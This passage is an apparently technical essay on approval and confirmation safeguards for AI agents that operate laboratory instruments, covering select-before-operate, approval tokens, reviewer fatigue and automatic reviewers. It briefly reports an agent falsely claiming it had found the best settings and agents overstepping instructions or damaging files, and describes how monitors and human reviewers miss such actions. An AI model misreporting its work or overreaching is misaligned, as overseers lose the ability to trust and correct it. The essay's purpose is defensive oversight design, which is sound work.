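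Suppose a polymer film is in the X-ray beam whenever the sample motor is between 0 and 5 millimetres. The motor is at 2.0, and a user asks to move the sample by 1.5 millimetres to reach a fresh spot. The confirmation screen shows a correct interpretation, "Move the sample from 2.0 to 3.5 mm", and the correct code, `sam.xr(1.5)`.

While she reads the screen, a colleague at another terminal moves the sample to 4.0 millimetres to check the alignment. She approves the command, and the sample moves to 5.5 millimetres, past the edge of the film. The next exposure records an empty holder. If the motor can travel to 10 millimetres, no limit stops the move.

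The software could avoid this by turning the request into an absolute move, `sam.xabs(3.5)`, before showing it. The sample then goes to the approved position wherever it starts, and sending the command twice doesn't move it further. However, the sample travels backwards from 4.0 instead of forwards from 2.0. That hardly matters for a small stage, but a robot arm could meet an obstacle that wasn't on the approved path. And if the colleague also reset the origin, 3.5 refers to a different physical position.

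A more general solution is to save the starting position with the approval and check it again just before the command runs. Here the software would find the motor at 4.0 instead of 2.0, refuse to move it, and show the user a new screen. The check needs a tolerance, perhaps 0.01 millimetres for this motor. If the tolerance is smaller than the normal variation in the reading, the software will keep asking people to approve the same move, which adds to approval fatigue.

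The colleague could still move the sample in the instant between the check and the command. To prevent that, the software has to reserve the motor before the check, so that nobody else can use it until the move is finished.

### Select-before-operate

Electric utilities dealt with a related problem decades ago, when a single-bit error in some early control protocols could make a device operate the wrong switch. The DNP Users Group's *DNP3 Specification* (2002) explains that utilities responded by requiring "I tell you twice" functions in their contracts. In the usual form, called select-before-operate, the control centre first tells the device which command it is about to send, and sends it only after the device confirms.

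DNP3, a protocol from the early 1990s for controlling remote equipment such as circuit breakers, offers this as an option. Software Toolbox's *TOP Server 6 DNP Advanced Operations*, a guide to one control program, describes the sequence:

1. The control centre sends a "select" message containing every parameter of the operation.
2. The remote unit starts a timer and sends back the same contents, without operating anything.
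3. The control centre compares the reply with its original message.
4. If they are identical, the control centre sends an "operate" message with the same parameters.
5. The remote unit compares the two messages, and acts only if they match and the timer hasn't run out.

When the remote unit rejects a command, it returns a code for the reason. For example, the timer may have expired, there may be no matching select message, or someone may have set a switch on the equipment to local control. Laboratory software should also give the reason, because a user who sees only "command failed" will probably try again.

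Select-before-operate does not itself require human confirmation. In Software Toolbox's program, a single write by the operator can trigger the whole exchange, with no human review between the two messages. *Outstations*, from the documentation for opendnp3, an open-source version of the protocol, describes the method as a holdover from when the industry didn't fully trust error-detecting codes. Those codes now catch most corrupted messages, but the method's exact-match requirement and time limit would still be useful in a laboratory.

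#### Reserving the device

In IEC 61850, a family of standards for electrical substations, selecting a device also reserves it for one control program until the command ends or a time limit passes, according to WinCC OA's *IEC 61850 Control Model*. Every message in the sequence must carry the same sender and sequence number. If another program tries to control the device in the meantime, that program receives a refusal, as Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security* explains. The standard also allows direct control without a selection, which can't prevent conflicts when two programs write at once.

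One version of the select message names only the device, while another also includes the value the operator intends to set. The second is the better model for laboratories, because reserving a heater keeps other people from using it, but the approval also has to be for a specific temperature.

The standard's "enhanced security" option means confirmed feedback, not protection against hackers. NettedAutomation's *What is “Control with Enhanced Security”?* (2015) explains this with the example of a spring-driven circuit breaker. The breaker opens at once, but the spring may then need time to recharge, so the device sends its final message only when it is ready for another command. Similarly, a heating stage can reach 250 degrees before its temperature has settled, so a plan shouldn't start the next measurement at the first reading of 250.

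DNP3's ordinary success reply means only that the device has started or queued the requested operation, according to Software Toolbox's list of codes and opendnp3's documentation. Yet Software Toolbox's description of the sequence presents the reply as proof that the device performed the operation. An interface that displays "done" after such a reply could easily mislead its user, so it should read the motor's position before reporting that the move is complete.

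| Problem | Does select-before-operate stop it? |
|---|---|
| Noise changes the device number in one message | Yes, because the messages no longer match |
| The operate message arrives late | Yes, because the timer has expired |
| An operate message arrives with no selection before it | Yes |
| Another program commands the same device in between | Yes under IEC 61850, because the device is reserved |
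| The operator picks the wrong device | No, both messages name the wrong device |
| An intruder sends both messages | No, this requires authentication |
| Conditions elsewhere make the action unsafe | No, this requires an interlock or a separate check |
| The device accepts the command but doesn't finish it | No, although IEC 61850's confirmed feedback reports the failure |

The designers of DNP3 deliberately left out access security because it was too complex. *DNP3 Secure Authentication v5* (2011) describes a separate mechanism for access security. A laboratory also needs to know who sent a command and whether it matches the approved one.

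#### When to reserve a laboratory instrument

Reserving an instrument before showing the confirmation screen prevents anything from changing while the person reads. This works for a review of a few seconds, but a careful one can take two minutes, and reserving a motor for that long would inconvenience everyone else at the beamline.

A long reservation can also leave the person deciding whether to operate the equipment looking at old readings. AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021), a guide to another control program, notes that DNP3 requires the next request after a select message to be the operate message. The program therefore stops collecting data from the unit while it waits.

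The software should usually reserve the instrument only after the user has reviewed and approved the action. It then reads the current state, compares it with the state on the approved screen, runs the command if they match, and releases the instrument. For a simple motor move, this adds very little time. In the earlier example, the software would reserve the motor, find it at 4.0 millimetres, release it and ask the user again.

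### Approval tokens at Duke University

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that ties each approval to the exact code an AI agent proposes to run. The researchers, at Duke University and the University of Maryland, used it on a trapped-ion experiment, which holds single charged atoms or molecules in place with electric fields and controls them with lasers. Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote its own programs for ARTIQ, the laboratory's control software. Restricting the agent to functions that staff had already inspected would have made it much less useful.

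The agent connects only to a program called the safety filter, which forwards a call to the control software only if the call has an approval token. Each automatically issued token covers one call with exactly specified contents, and the filter invalidates the token when the call runs. The agent can't transfer it to another call or use it for two calls, even at the same time. If the agent changes one number in its program, it needs a new token.

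#### Automatic approval

For most programs, the filter issues the token without human approval. It first looks for forbidden operations in the code, such as commands to the host computer. It then runs the program in a simulator on a separate computer to list every hardware operation the program would perform. The filter compares each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse with limits that the operator has set for that device.

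The filter issues a token if every value is within the limits and blocks the call if any value is outside them. By default, it also blocks the call when the check gives no clear result, for example because the simulator is unreachable, or when the device has no configured limits. If limits are missing, the operator can add them or approve that particular call by hand. A simulator crash overnight therefore delays the experiment instead of letting the agent continue unchecked.

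Automatic review is meant only for programs that set all their hardware operations before reading any measurement. The simulator's light detector always returns a count of zero, so if a program chose its next pulse based on the count, the simulation would show only one of the program's possible paths. The agent's calibration programs didn't need such choices, and the agent could still look at the results after each run and write a different program for the next one.

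#### Stored approvals

The agent often resubmits the same program, and simulating it each time would be wasteful. After a program passes, the filter stores its hash, a short value calculated from the program's contents. If the agent later submits an identical program, the filter issues a fresh token without simulating it again. Any change to the program produces a different hash, so the stored approval doesn't apply.

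However, the stored approval never expires and doesn't depend on the current limits. Suppose the limit on a signal's amplitude is 0.8 on Monday, and the filter approves a program that uses 0.7. On Tuesday the operator lowers the limit to 0.6 because an amplifier is overheating. On Wednesday the agent submits Monday's program again, and the filter lets it run at 0.7.

Wang and colleagues rely on the operator to cancel the affected approvals after tightening a limit. The filter doesn't detect the change or work out which programs it affects. The researchers chose not to re-simulate every stored program because limits change often during routine tuning and this would take too long.

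That is understandable, but it relies on someone remembering an extra task just when they are worried about the equipment. The filter could instead store each program's limits with its fingerprint. When the agent next submitted the program, the filter would compare those limits with the current ones and repeat the simulation only if they differed, so programs that nobody used again would not be simulated again.

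#### Approval by a person

Some actions always need a person's approval, mainly those that could cause irreversible damage. The operator also approves actions with serious consequences for the experiment, such as switching off the radio-frequency field that holds the ions. The trap then loses all its ions, and someone has to load new ones.

Instruments outside the simulator need human approval too. The agent used one of these, a waveform generator connected to a magnetic coil, to cancel magnetic noise from the 60 Hz power supply. The measured signal first collapsed after about 180 microseconds without this correction, but lasted about 1.5 milliseconds with it.

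Human-issued tokens can allow a set number of uses, so that the operator doesn't have to approve every repetition of an action. They stay valid across sessions, and the operator can inspect or cancel them at any time. A quota is convenient for work like the noise correction, but it can be risky when the effects of repeated uses add up. At a beamline, a token for ten uses of `sam.xr(1.5)` would allow a total movement of 15 millimetres. A laboratory that copies this feature should approve the total as well as the single step, and give the token an expiry date so that unused approvals don't remain available for weeks.

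#### Withheld hardware and the audit log

The researchers prevented the agent from operating two hazardous devices. One releases oxygen into the vacuum chamber, where it reacts with a trapped calcium ion as the first step in making the molecule they study. Its valve and high-voltage line appear in the simulator's list of operations, but the operator's configuration forbids them, so any program that uses them fails the review. The other is the oven that supplies atoms to the trap. It runs from a separate power supply, and the agent has no connection to it.

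The second method is easier to trust because it doesn't depend on the filter being set correctly. It isn't always practical, though, because the oxygen device shares the control system that the agent needs for everything else.

The filter records every call and approval decision in an append-only log, where it can add entries but not change existing ones. The log is particularly useful here because the agent worked across many separate sessions. If researchers later find that a device has the wrong setting, they can trace which program set it and whether a person or the simulator approved that program.

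#### What the tokens protect

The researchers tested the filter on 1,932 scripts, many of them written to defeat it. It approved all 631 ordinary calibration programs and blocked every direct attempt to exceed a configured limit, but the researchers found gaps that they still plan to close. They designed it to catch an agent's mistakes, not to stop a determined attacker. The filter also depends on the operator to list the devices and set sensible limits.

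A token doesn't mean that the experiment is a good idea. During the noise correction, the agent repeatedly reported that it had found the best settings when it hadn't, and the operator had to suggest a different approach. Every program the agent ran could still have been safe for the hardware.

In the example of the relative move, a token that recorded only the exact command also wouldn't have protected the user, because the approved command, `sam.xr(1.5)`, was the one that ran. A beamline that adopts tokens therefore needs to include the starting position in each token, or at least in tokens for actions whose result depends on it.

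### Simulated keystrokes and managed queues

A carefully checked approval is of little use if the command then goes to the wrong place. This can happen with VISION, which enters commands by simulating typing in the Bluesky terminal, a method Mathur and colleagues themselves call not robust.

Simulated keystrokes usually go to whichever window is active. If a user approves a command and then clicks on another window, the text may end up in an email or, more seriously, in a terminal that controls something else. Even the right terminal can cause trouble. If a colleague has typed `for i in range(10):` there and left the loop unfinished, an approved `sam.measure(5)` could become its body, and the next press of Enter would expose the sample for 50 seconds instead of five.

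A keyboard also gives the sending program no reply. The program can record that it typed the command, but it needs another way to check whether the terminal accepted it or returned an error.

With a managed queue, the assistant sends the request directly to a service that accepts or refuses it. *Bluesky Queue Server* (Gavrilov, 2024) lists autonomous control among the purposes of Bluesky's version. Bluesky's *Introduction for Users* says that the service validates submitted items, can lock the queue against other programs, and lets staff limit which plans and devices each group of users may use. It also keeps a history of the plans it has run, which makes it easier to compare what happened with what was approved.

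A queue alone does not guarantee that the approved code runs. The Queue Server also accepts uploaded scripts, which can change existing plans, functions and devices. According to Bluesky's *Features and Configuration*, the server restricts plans and devices by matching their names. A permitted plan therefore stays permitted if someone changes its code but keeps its name. The approval should include a fingerprint of the plan's code, and the agent's account should not be allowed to upload scripts.

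A queue can also lengthen the gap between approval and execution. A scan approved at 10 a.m. may not start until 2 p.m., after other scans have moved the motors and changed the temperature. The software needs to check the starting state when the scan reaches the front of the queue, since a check at submission would be four hours old. The later check also detects if someone has moved a motor by hand.

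A queue is the better choice for a new system. Many beamline scientists will still want a terminal for unusual work, and Mathur and colleagues suggest a combined window in which typed commands and the assistant share one session. Until a beamline has such a window, the assistant could copy the approved code for the user to paste into the terminal. Pasting is slower, but the user can see where the command is going.

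### What an approval record needs

The time limit on an approval should depend on how quickly the instrument's state can change. Five minutes may be reasonable for a motor that several people use, while approval for an overnight campaign has to last until morning, with a check of the instrument before each step. If an approval expires mid-plan, the software should normally finish the current step and hold the next one, because stopping a robot arm mid-movement could cause a new problem.

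The record also needs a place for the result, including any refusal and the reason for it. The other contents each correspond to a reason for the approval to lapse:

| The record contains | The approval lapses when |
|---|---|
| The exact code and its fingerprint | Anyone changes the code |
| The versions of the functions it uses and the limits it passed | Anyone changes those functions or limits |
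| The instrument and session in which it may run | The session ends or restarts |
| The starting state on the approved screen, with tolerances | The instrument is outside those tolerances, or someone changes the sample |
| The requester, the approver and the interpretation they saw | The approver withdraws it |
| The time of approval and a time limit | The time limit passes |
| The number of permitted runs, normally one | The instrument has started that many runs |

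## Why reviewers approve wrong actions

If a tired scientist approves `sam.thabs(10)` when the sample should tilt to 15 degrees, an approval token only ensures that it tilts to exactly 10. The value of the approval record depends on whether the reviewer noticed what the command would do. The largest direct test of whether people notice comes from software development, where AI agents have been asking for permission much longer than at beamlines.

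### The 1,053-tester study

Claude Code is a program in which an AI model writes code and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before most commands. In August 2026, its developer, Anthropic, replaced most of these requests with an automatic reviewer called auto mode. To support the change, Anthropic published an experiment in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

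The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The published figures also give the overlap:

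| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, about 5 percent. Adding a tester's review to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. A person who saw only a few doubtful commands might do better, since these testers were also answering all the routine prompts.

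The testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't explain why they missed about 83 percent near the start. They may have already had the habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work, or they may not have worried much about files that weren't theirs.

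Anthropic also found that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't show that they review carelessly, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent if 97 percent of the commands were safe. The planted command is much better evidence because the right answer is known.

When the agent presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject 39 percent, but this figure doesn't measure how often they catch wrong plans, because a developer may reject a good plan in favor of another approach. People also overrule correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode an AI's advice in 30.5 percent of trials. The AI was right three-quarters of the time, and about two-thirds of the overrides replaced correct advice.

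### How far this applies to laboratories

The testers had little to lose, so scientists protecting their own samples may read more carefully. A well-designed beamline assistant might also ask for confirmation ten times in a session instead of fifty. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while `sam.thabs(10)` looks as harmless as `sam.thabs(15)`. It is hard to say whether scientists would do better or worse than the testers overall.

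The company was also justifying a product change, and it didn't report in its article how many safe commands the testers or auto mode stopped in the experiment. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests won't produce safe behaviour, but he points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that auto mode still let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

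The 89 percent figure applies even less well to laboratories than the 13.6 percent figure does. Auto mode looks for actions such as deleting data or sending it to outsiders, but a laboratory would need a reviewer that can recognize dangers such as heating that would melt a polymer film. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and actions that could destroy an irreplaceable sample deserve at least as much care.

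People did much better in a different experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. People who had to approve or block each action individually blocked 59.6 percent of these.

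The actions appeared in plain language, which probably helped, and more than a third of them were unwanted, so participants had good reason to stay alert. If only 2 percent of an instrument agent's actions are wrong, a reviewer could easily go a whole shift without seeing one. The coding study, with its single planted command, is closer to laboratory work in this respect.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how often working scientists catch wrong instrument commands from an AI. Angelopoulos and colleagues reported that their laboratory agent cut interface actions about tenfold, but they didn't test whether a scientist would have noticed the procedure that left out fetching a beaker. The same gap exists for plant operators. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines wrong AI explanations for an energy grid and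 assumes that they would mislead an operator, but acknowledges that this is untested.

### Habituation

People gradually stop reading a message that has never mattered, which psychologists call habituation. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, measured how strong this effect can be. They asked 872 people to answer the same dialog box as many times as they could in five minutes. At first, one field showed how many boxes they had dismissed. Halfway through, it changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early.

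Only 14 percent of people with an ordinary dialog box pressed "No" the first time the instruction appeared. In another group, which saw the box only 22 times before the change, 13 percent did. A 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, *Harder to Ignore?*, added people who had seen fewer repetitions. With an ordinary box, more repetition cut the share who responded to the change to about a third.

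Similarly, if a beamline screen has included "Shutter closed, sample in position" for a few dozen approvals in a row, the user may not notice when the line changes to "Shutter open".

Habituation also makes a run of approvals hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust. Software shouldn't stop asking for confirmation just because a user has approved twenty sample movements in a row.

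### Over-reliance on automation

Even a reviewer who reads everything may accept a wrong answer because a computer suggested it, an error known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how large this bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

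The least experienced radiologists rated 19.8 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 79.7 percent when it was right. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. An assistant that interprets the first ten requests of a beamline visit correctly could leave its user similarly prone to approving a wrong interpretation later, and many visitors are closer in experience to the least experienced radiologists.

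The effect is sometimes smaller. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. The participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which may have made them harder to sway, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Time pressure and alarm overload

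Scientists with only a few hours of beamtime left have reason to rush approvals, because 30 careful reviews at two minutes each would take an hour. Nurses face a similar problem when hospital rules require two of them to check a medicine. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague made nurses less likely to do the check. Some nurses deliberately skipped it when the risk seemed low or they trusted a colleague's accuracy.

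Control room operators also face alarm overload. A failed pump can set off alarms for low flow, high temperature and high pressure within seconds, and the operator has to work out that the pump caused them all. Unlike habituation, alarm overload can make an operator fail even the first time they see the alarms.

*Managing the unexpected* (2025) reports an experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant, in which operators responded to alarms with four different kinds of support. The researchers found signs in the operators' logged behaviour that predicted a correct response. A beamline could look for similar signs, since its control software already records what people do. Operators who depend on AI guidance, however, may monitor the plant less closely.

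At a beamline, an approval request may appear just as alarms go off because the detector is saturated and the heating stage has passed its target temperature. The software should normally hold the request until the user has dealt with the alarms, then recheck the instrument before showing the request. If the proposed action is a response to one of the alarms, the software should display which one.

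### Asking fewer questions

The rule for when to ask implies that even a trivial question can do harm by using up the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and finds that sending more actions for approval can make the whole system less safe. Because this result comes from a model, it shows that the effect is possible but not how many questions a beamline scientist can handle.

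People also turn off approval prompts when they get too many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files, and weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information, for example by showing a short command that ran a long script. Some reports involved both. A laboratory can prevent users from turning off approval for a heater, but they may still approve prompts without reading them.

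Asking reviewers fewer questions may not by itself improve their answers. In Yan's experiment, one group had an AI model approve some actions automatically, which cut the number of questions from 18 to 10. The model referred all seven unwanted actions to people, but they blocked only 53.9 percent of them, slightly fewer than the group that answered every question. The decisions took about two minutes in total, which may have been too short for reviewers to get tired.

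The obvious cost is that nobody reviews the actions that no longer need approval, so the automatic limits on them have to work properly.

### Approving a plan

A plan lets the reviewer make one larger judgment instead of a series of small ones. The 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people at least engage with the plan, but nobody has yet shown that they find more errors this way. Planting an error in a plan would be the natural way to test this.

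The interface should also ask why the user rejected a plan. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), people played operators who knew facts that an AI agent needed. Of their replies to wrong plans, 43 percent rejected the plan or hinted at a problem without giving the fact that would correct it. If a scientist clicks "reject" because the holder is empty but doesn't say so, the agent may change the exposure time and propose measuring the empty holder again.

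Deciding still further ahead can make things worse. Yan had a third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When asked, they approved 67 percent of the unwanted actions, compared with 40 percent in the group that reviewed each action individually. Overall they blocked about 40 percent of them, but felt as much in control as the other groups.

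These were broad rules about an assistant, so the result is more a warning about general permissions such as "allow heating" than direct evidence against plans with exact temperatures and exposure times.

### Showing what is unusual

Highlighting a value has little effect once people have stopped looking. When Bravo-Lillo and colleagues put the important field in yellow on black, 15 percent of people noticed the change, compared with 14 percent without highlighting. With the shorter run of 22 boxes, highlighting raised the share from 13 to 19 percent. The highlight was there from the beginning, so people could get used to it too. A beamline screen should highlight only values that differ from normal, although this also needs testing.

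Explaining the consequence may help more. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines actions that are wrong mainly because of earlier steps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor, and both the recipient and the file name look fine.

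Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about forbidden actions, using one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
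| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the last two screens was 7.9 percentage points, but the data were also consistent with no difference. People took twice as long with the last screen as with the first and found it considerably harder to use. The last screen didn't help with errors that depended on several linked steps. People approved seven of 30 forbidden actions of this kind with either of the last two screens.

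For a beamline, the equivalent would be "This is the tenth exposure at this spot, and the total dose will exceed the limit you set".

A picture can help reviewers catch mistakes without adding another question. In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, which covers more than 2.5 million hospital orders, clinicians placed fewer orders for the wrong patient when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record. The study was observational, so something else may explain part of the difference. Many beamlines could easily try showing a live camera image of the sample holder, which should make an empty holder obvious.

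### Asking for the critical value

In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment, making people retype the contents of the important field before continuing worked best. Of these people, 73 percent noticed the changed instruction at once, about five times the rate with the ordinary box. Adding a delay or requiring people to move the mouse across the text also worked, with rates between 43 and 59 percent. In the follow-up, the two designs that made people interact with the field remained just as effective with repetition.

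Those participants were paid 50 cents to dismiss meaningless boxes, but a hospital trial found a benefit in real work. In *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three versions of an ordering system and followed 901,776 ordering sessions. One version required a single click to confirm the patient's identity, and another required the clinician to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before ordering anything.

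The researchers counted orders that a clinician quickly cancelled and then placed for another patient, since about three-quarters of these were wrong-patient errors. Clicking to confirm reduced the odds of such an order by 16 percent, and entering the details reduced them by 40 percent. This is probably the most useful result for designing a confirmation step, because the errors were real and rare.

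When errors are rare, the remedy also takes more time for each error it prevents. Columbia University's *Our Impact* puts the earlier error rate at about 58 per 100,000 orders, so a 40 percent reduction would prevent roughly 23 errors per 100,000, or one for every 4,300 orders. If entering the details takes five seconds, preventing one error takes about six hours of typing. With a laboratory agent that gets 2 percent of commands wrong, preventing an error would take much less typing.

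On an instrument, the user should enter the value they intend before seeing the AI's. For the tilt request, the screen could show the question, "What angle should the sample end at?" If the user types 15 and the code has 10, software detects the mismatch even if the user would never have noticed it. If the user sees 10 first and has to retype it, they may well copy the mistake.

Asking users to type a value themselves works only for values they have thought about. Someone who doesn't know that the heating rate matters can't supply a sensible one, so a default still needs a clear explanation. Choosing from a short list would be quicker than typing, but the AI's answer shouldn't be preselected. Typing a value for every small movement would be infuriating, so it makes sense to reserve this step for actions such as heating the only sample. Nobody appears to have tested this method on laboratory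 instruments.

### Adding a second reviewer

A second person helps mainly if they check the action independently. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to children in hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double-check, but it was rarely independent because the second nurse usually already knew the first nurse's answer. With this kind of check, errors were no less frequent or serious than when one nurse checked alone. Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

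People also skip much of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted errors, clinicians completed a median of one of the seven items on a double-check.

At a beamline, a colleague who is asked "250 degrees, all right?" will probably say yes. It would be better for the colleague to read the original request and write down the final temperature without seeing the code or the first reviewer's answer. This takes longer, and a colleague may not be available.

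Whether a wrong action gets approved also depends on which colleague reviews it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that the reviewer have the expertise to judge the work and not benefit from its approval. A visitor whose beamtime ends at midnight benefits from almost any approval that keeps the experiment going. The beamline scientist can refuse more easily, but may have several other groups to look after.

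### Passing on only the doubtful cases

An automatic reviewer doesn't get bored, which makes it appealing to have one handle the clear cases and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such reviewer. Fixed rules first allow plainly safe actions, such as reading a file. A language model then makes a quick yes-or-no decision on the rest, leaning towards blocking. If it blocks an action, it examines the action again, reasoning at length before deciding.

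On 10,000 real actions by the company's staff, the quick stage alone blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. A blocked agent normally looks for a safer way to continue, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it has to stop and involve the user.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. A laboratory could copy this part of the design quite easily.

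Auto mode's reviewer missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that the developers examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. On a laboratory instrument, a reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "warm it up a bit" as permission to heat to 250 degrees. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode on requests whose ambiguity makes consent hard to judge.

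Human review can still fail. When an AI model refers the cases it is unsure about to people, showing them the model's answer may bring back automation bias. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance.

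*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) similarly found that people over-relied on a model's judgment and reasoning in low-confidence cases. Showing two opposing judgments seemed to reduce this over-reliance. A beamline screen could therefore display "Did you want the sample to end at 10 degrees or 15?" instead of "The reviewer thinks 10 degrees is probably right. Approve?"

A laboratory would need to test this kind of automatic reviewer on its own commands before letting it replace any human approval. Until then, the laboratory could run the reviewer alongside people and use it only to block actions or ask extra questions. The reviewer would add some false alarms, but it couldn't start the heater by wrongly judging an action safe.

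## Measuring whether a confirmation step works

Papers on laboratory assistants usually report how often the AI writes the right command. That figure doesn't show how often the confirmation step stops a wrong command, or how much harm the remaining ones do. An accurate assistant can have a useless confirmation step, and a good confirmation step can make a mediocre assistant reasonably safe. The number of wrong actions that still run is:

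remaining errors = N × e × (1 − a) × (1 − h)

N is the number of actions the AI proposes, and e is the share that are wrong. The detection rates are a, the share of wrong actions that the automatic checks stop, and h, the share of those getting past the checks that the reviewer stops.

Suppose an assistant proposes 500 actions in a week and 4 percent of them, or 20, are wrong. Automatic checks stop 70 percent of these, leaving six for the reviewer. If the reviewer stops half of those six (h = 50 percent), three wrong actions run. If the reviewer does no better than the testers in Anthropic's coding study, who stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, about five run.

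A laboratory could halve the three remaining errors by halving the AI's error rate, by raising a from 70 to 85 percent, or by raising h from 50 to 75 percent. But these numbers affect one another. If the checks never block a correct action, the reviewer in this example sees 486 actions, of which only one in 81 is wrong. Better AI or better checks would make wrong actions even rarer, and the reviewer might then pay less attention.

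### Testing the reviewer on the right errors

The value of h has to be measured on errors that pass the automatic checks, because the reviewer will see only those. Suppose a laboratory switches off the checks and tests its reviewers on all 20 wrong actions from the example. The reviewers spot 12 of the 14 that the checks would have stopped, such as an energy far outside the beamline's range, but only one of the six that look plausible. That is 13 of 20, or 65 percent. If reviewers caught 65 percent of the six errors that pass the checks, about two would remain, but in normal use five will remain.

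The coding study shows a similar pattern in real data. Its testers stopped only about 5 percent of the dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer missed.

Radiotherapy has the same problem with overlapping checks. Before a machine treats a patient, medical physicists and others review the treatment plan. *Quality control quantification* found that seven checks together could catch 97 percent of the incidents it examined, and that adding more checks didn't raise the figure. A check that works well on its own may add nothing if the others already catch the same errors.

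Software checks can also raise h on the errors they leave for the reviewer. This happens when they remove mostly errors that people find hard to spot, such as eight pipette tips being 0.8 millimetres too wide for a trough, and leave errors that people notice better than software does, such as an empty sample holder. A laboratory can't tell whether its own checks raise or lower h without testing them.

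### From remaining errors to harm

Three remaining errors may waste a few minutes or ruin the whole experiment. Suppose five of the six wrong actions reaching the reviewer are stage movements that would waste five minutes each, and the sixth is a heating command that would waste an eight-hour shift. A reviewer who stops all five movements but misses the heating command has an h of 83 percent and loses 480 minutes, while one who stops only the heating command has an h of 17 percent and loses 25 minutes. A laboratory should measure h separately for each type of error, then multiply the number of remaining errors of that type by the loss each would cause.

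The loss from a mistake can be very large. A participant in *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of why scientists avoid AI for physical laboratory work, feared that one mistake during brain surgery on a rat could waste ten hours in the operating room and the months he had spent training the animal.

Anthropic tried to measure the remaining harm directly, using coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

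These percentages cover only flagged sessions, and people may choose different modes for different kinds of work, so the comparison doesn't prove that auto mode caused the difference. The two scales would still be useful in a laboratory, because a sample that melts when the scientist asked for 250 degrees is a different failure from one that melts when the AI misheard 215 as 250.

### EnvTrace and the AI's error rate

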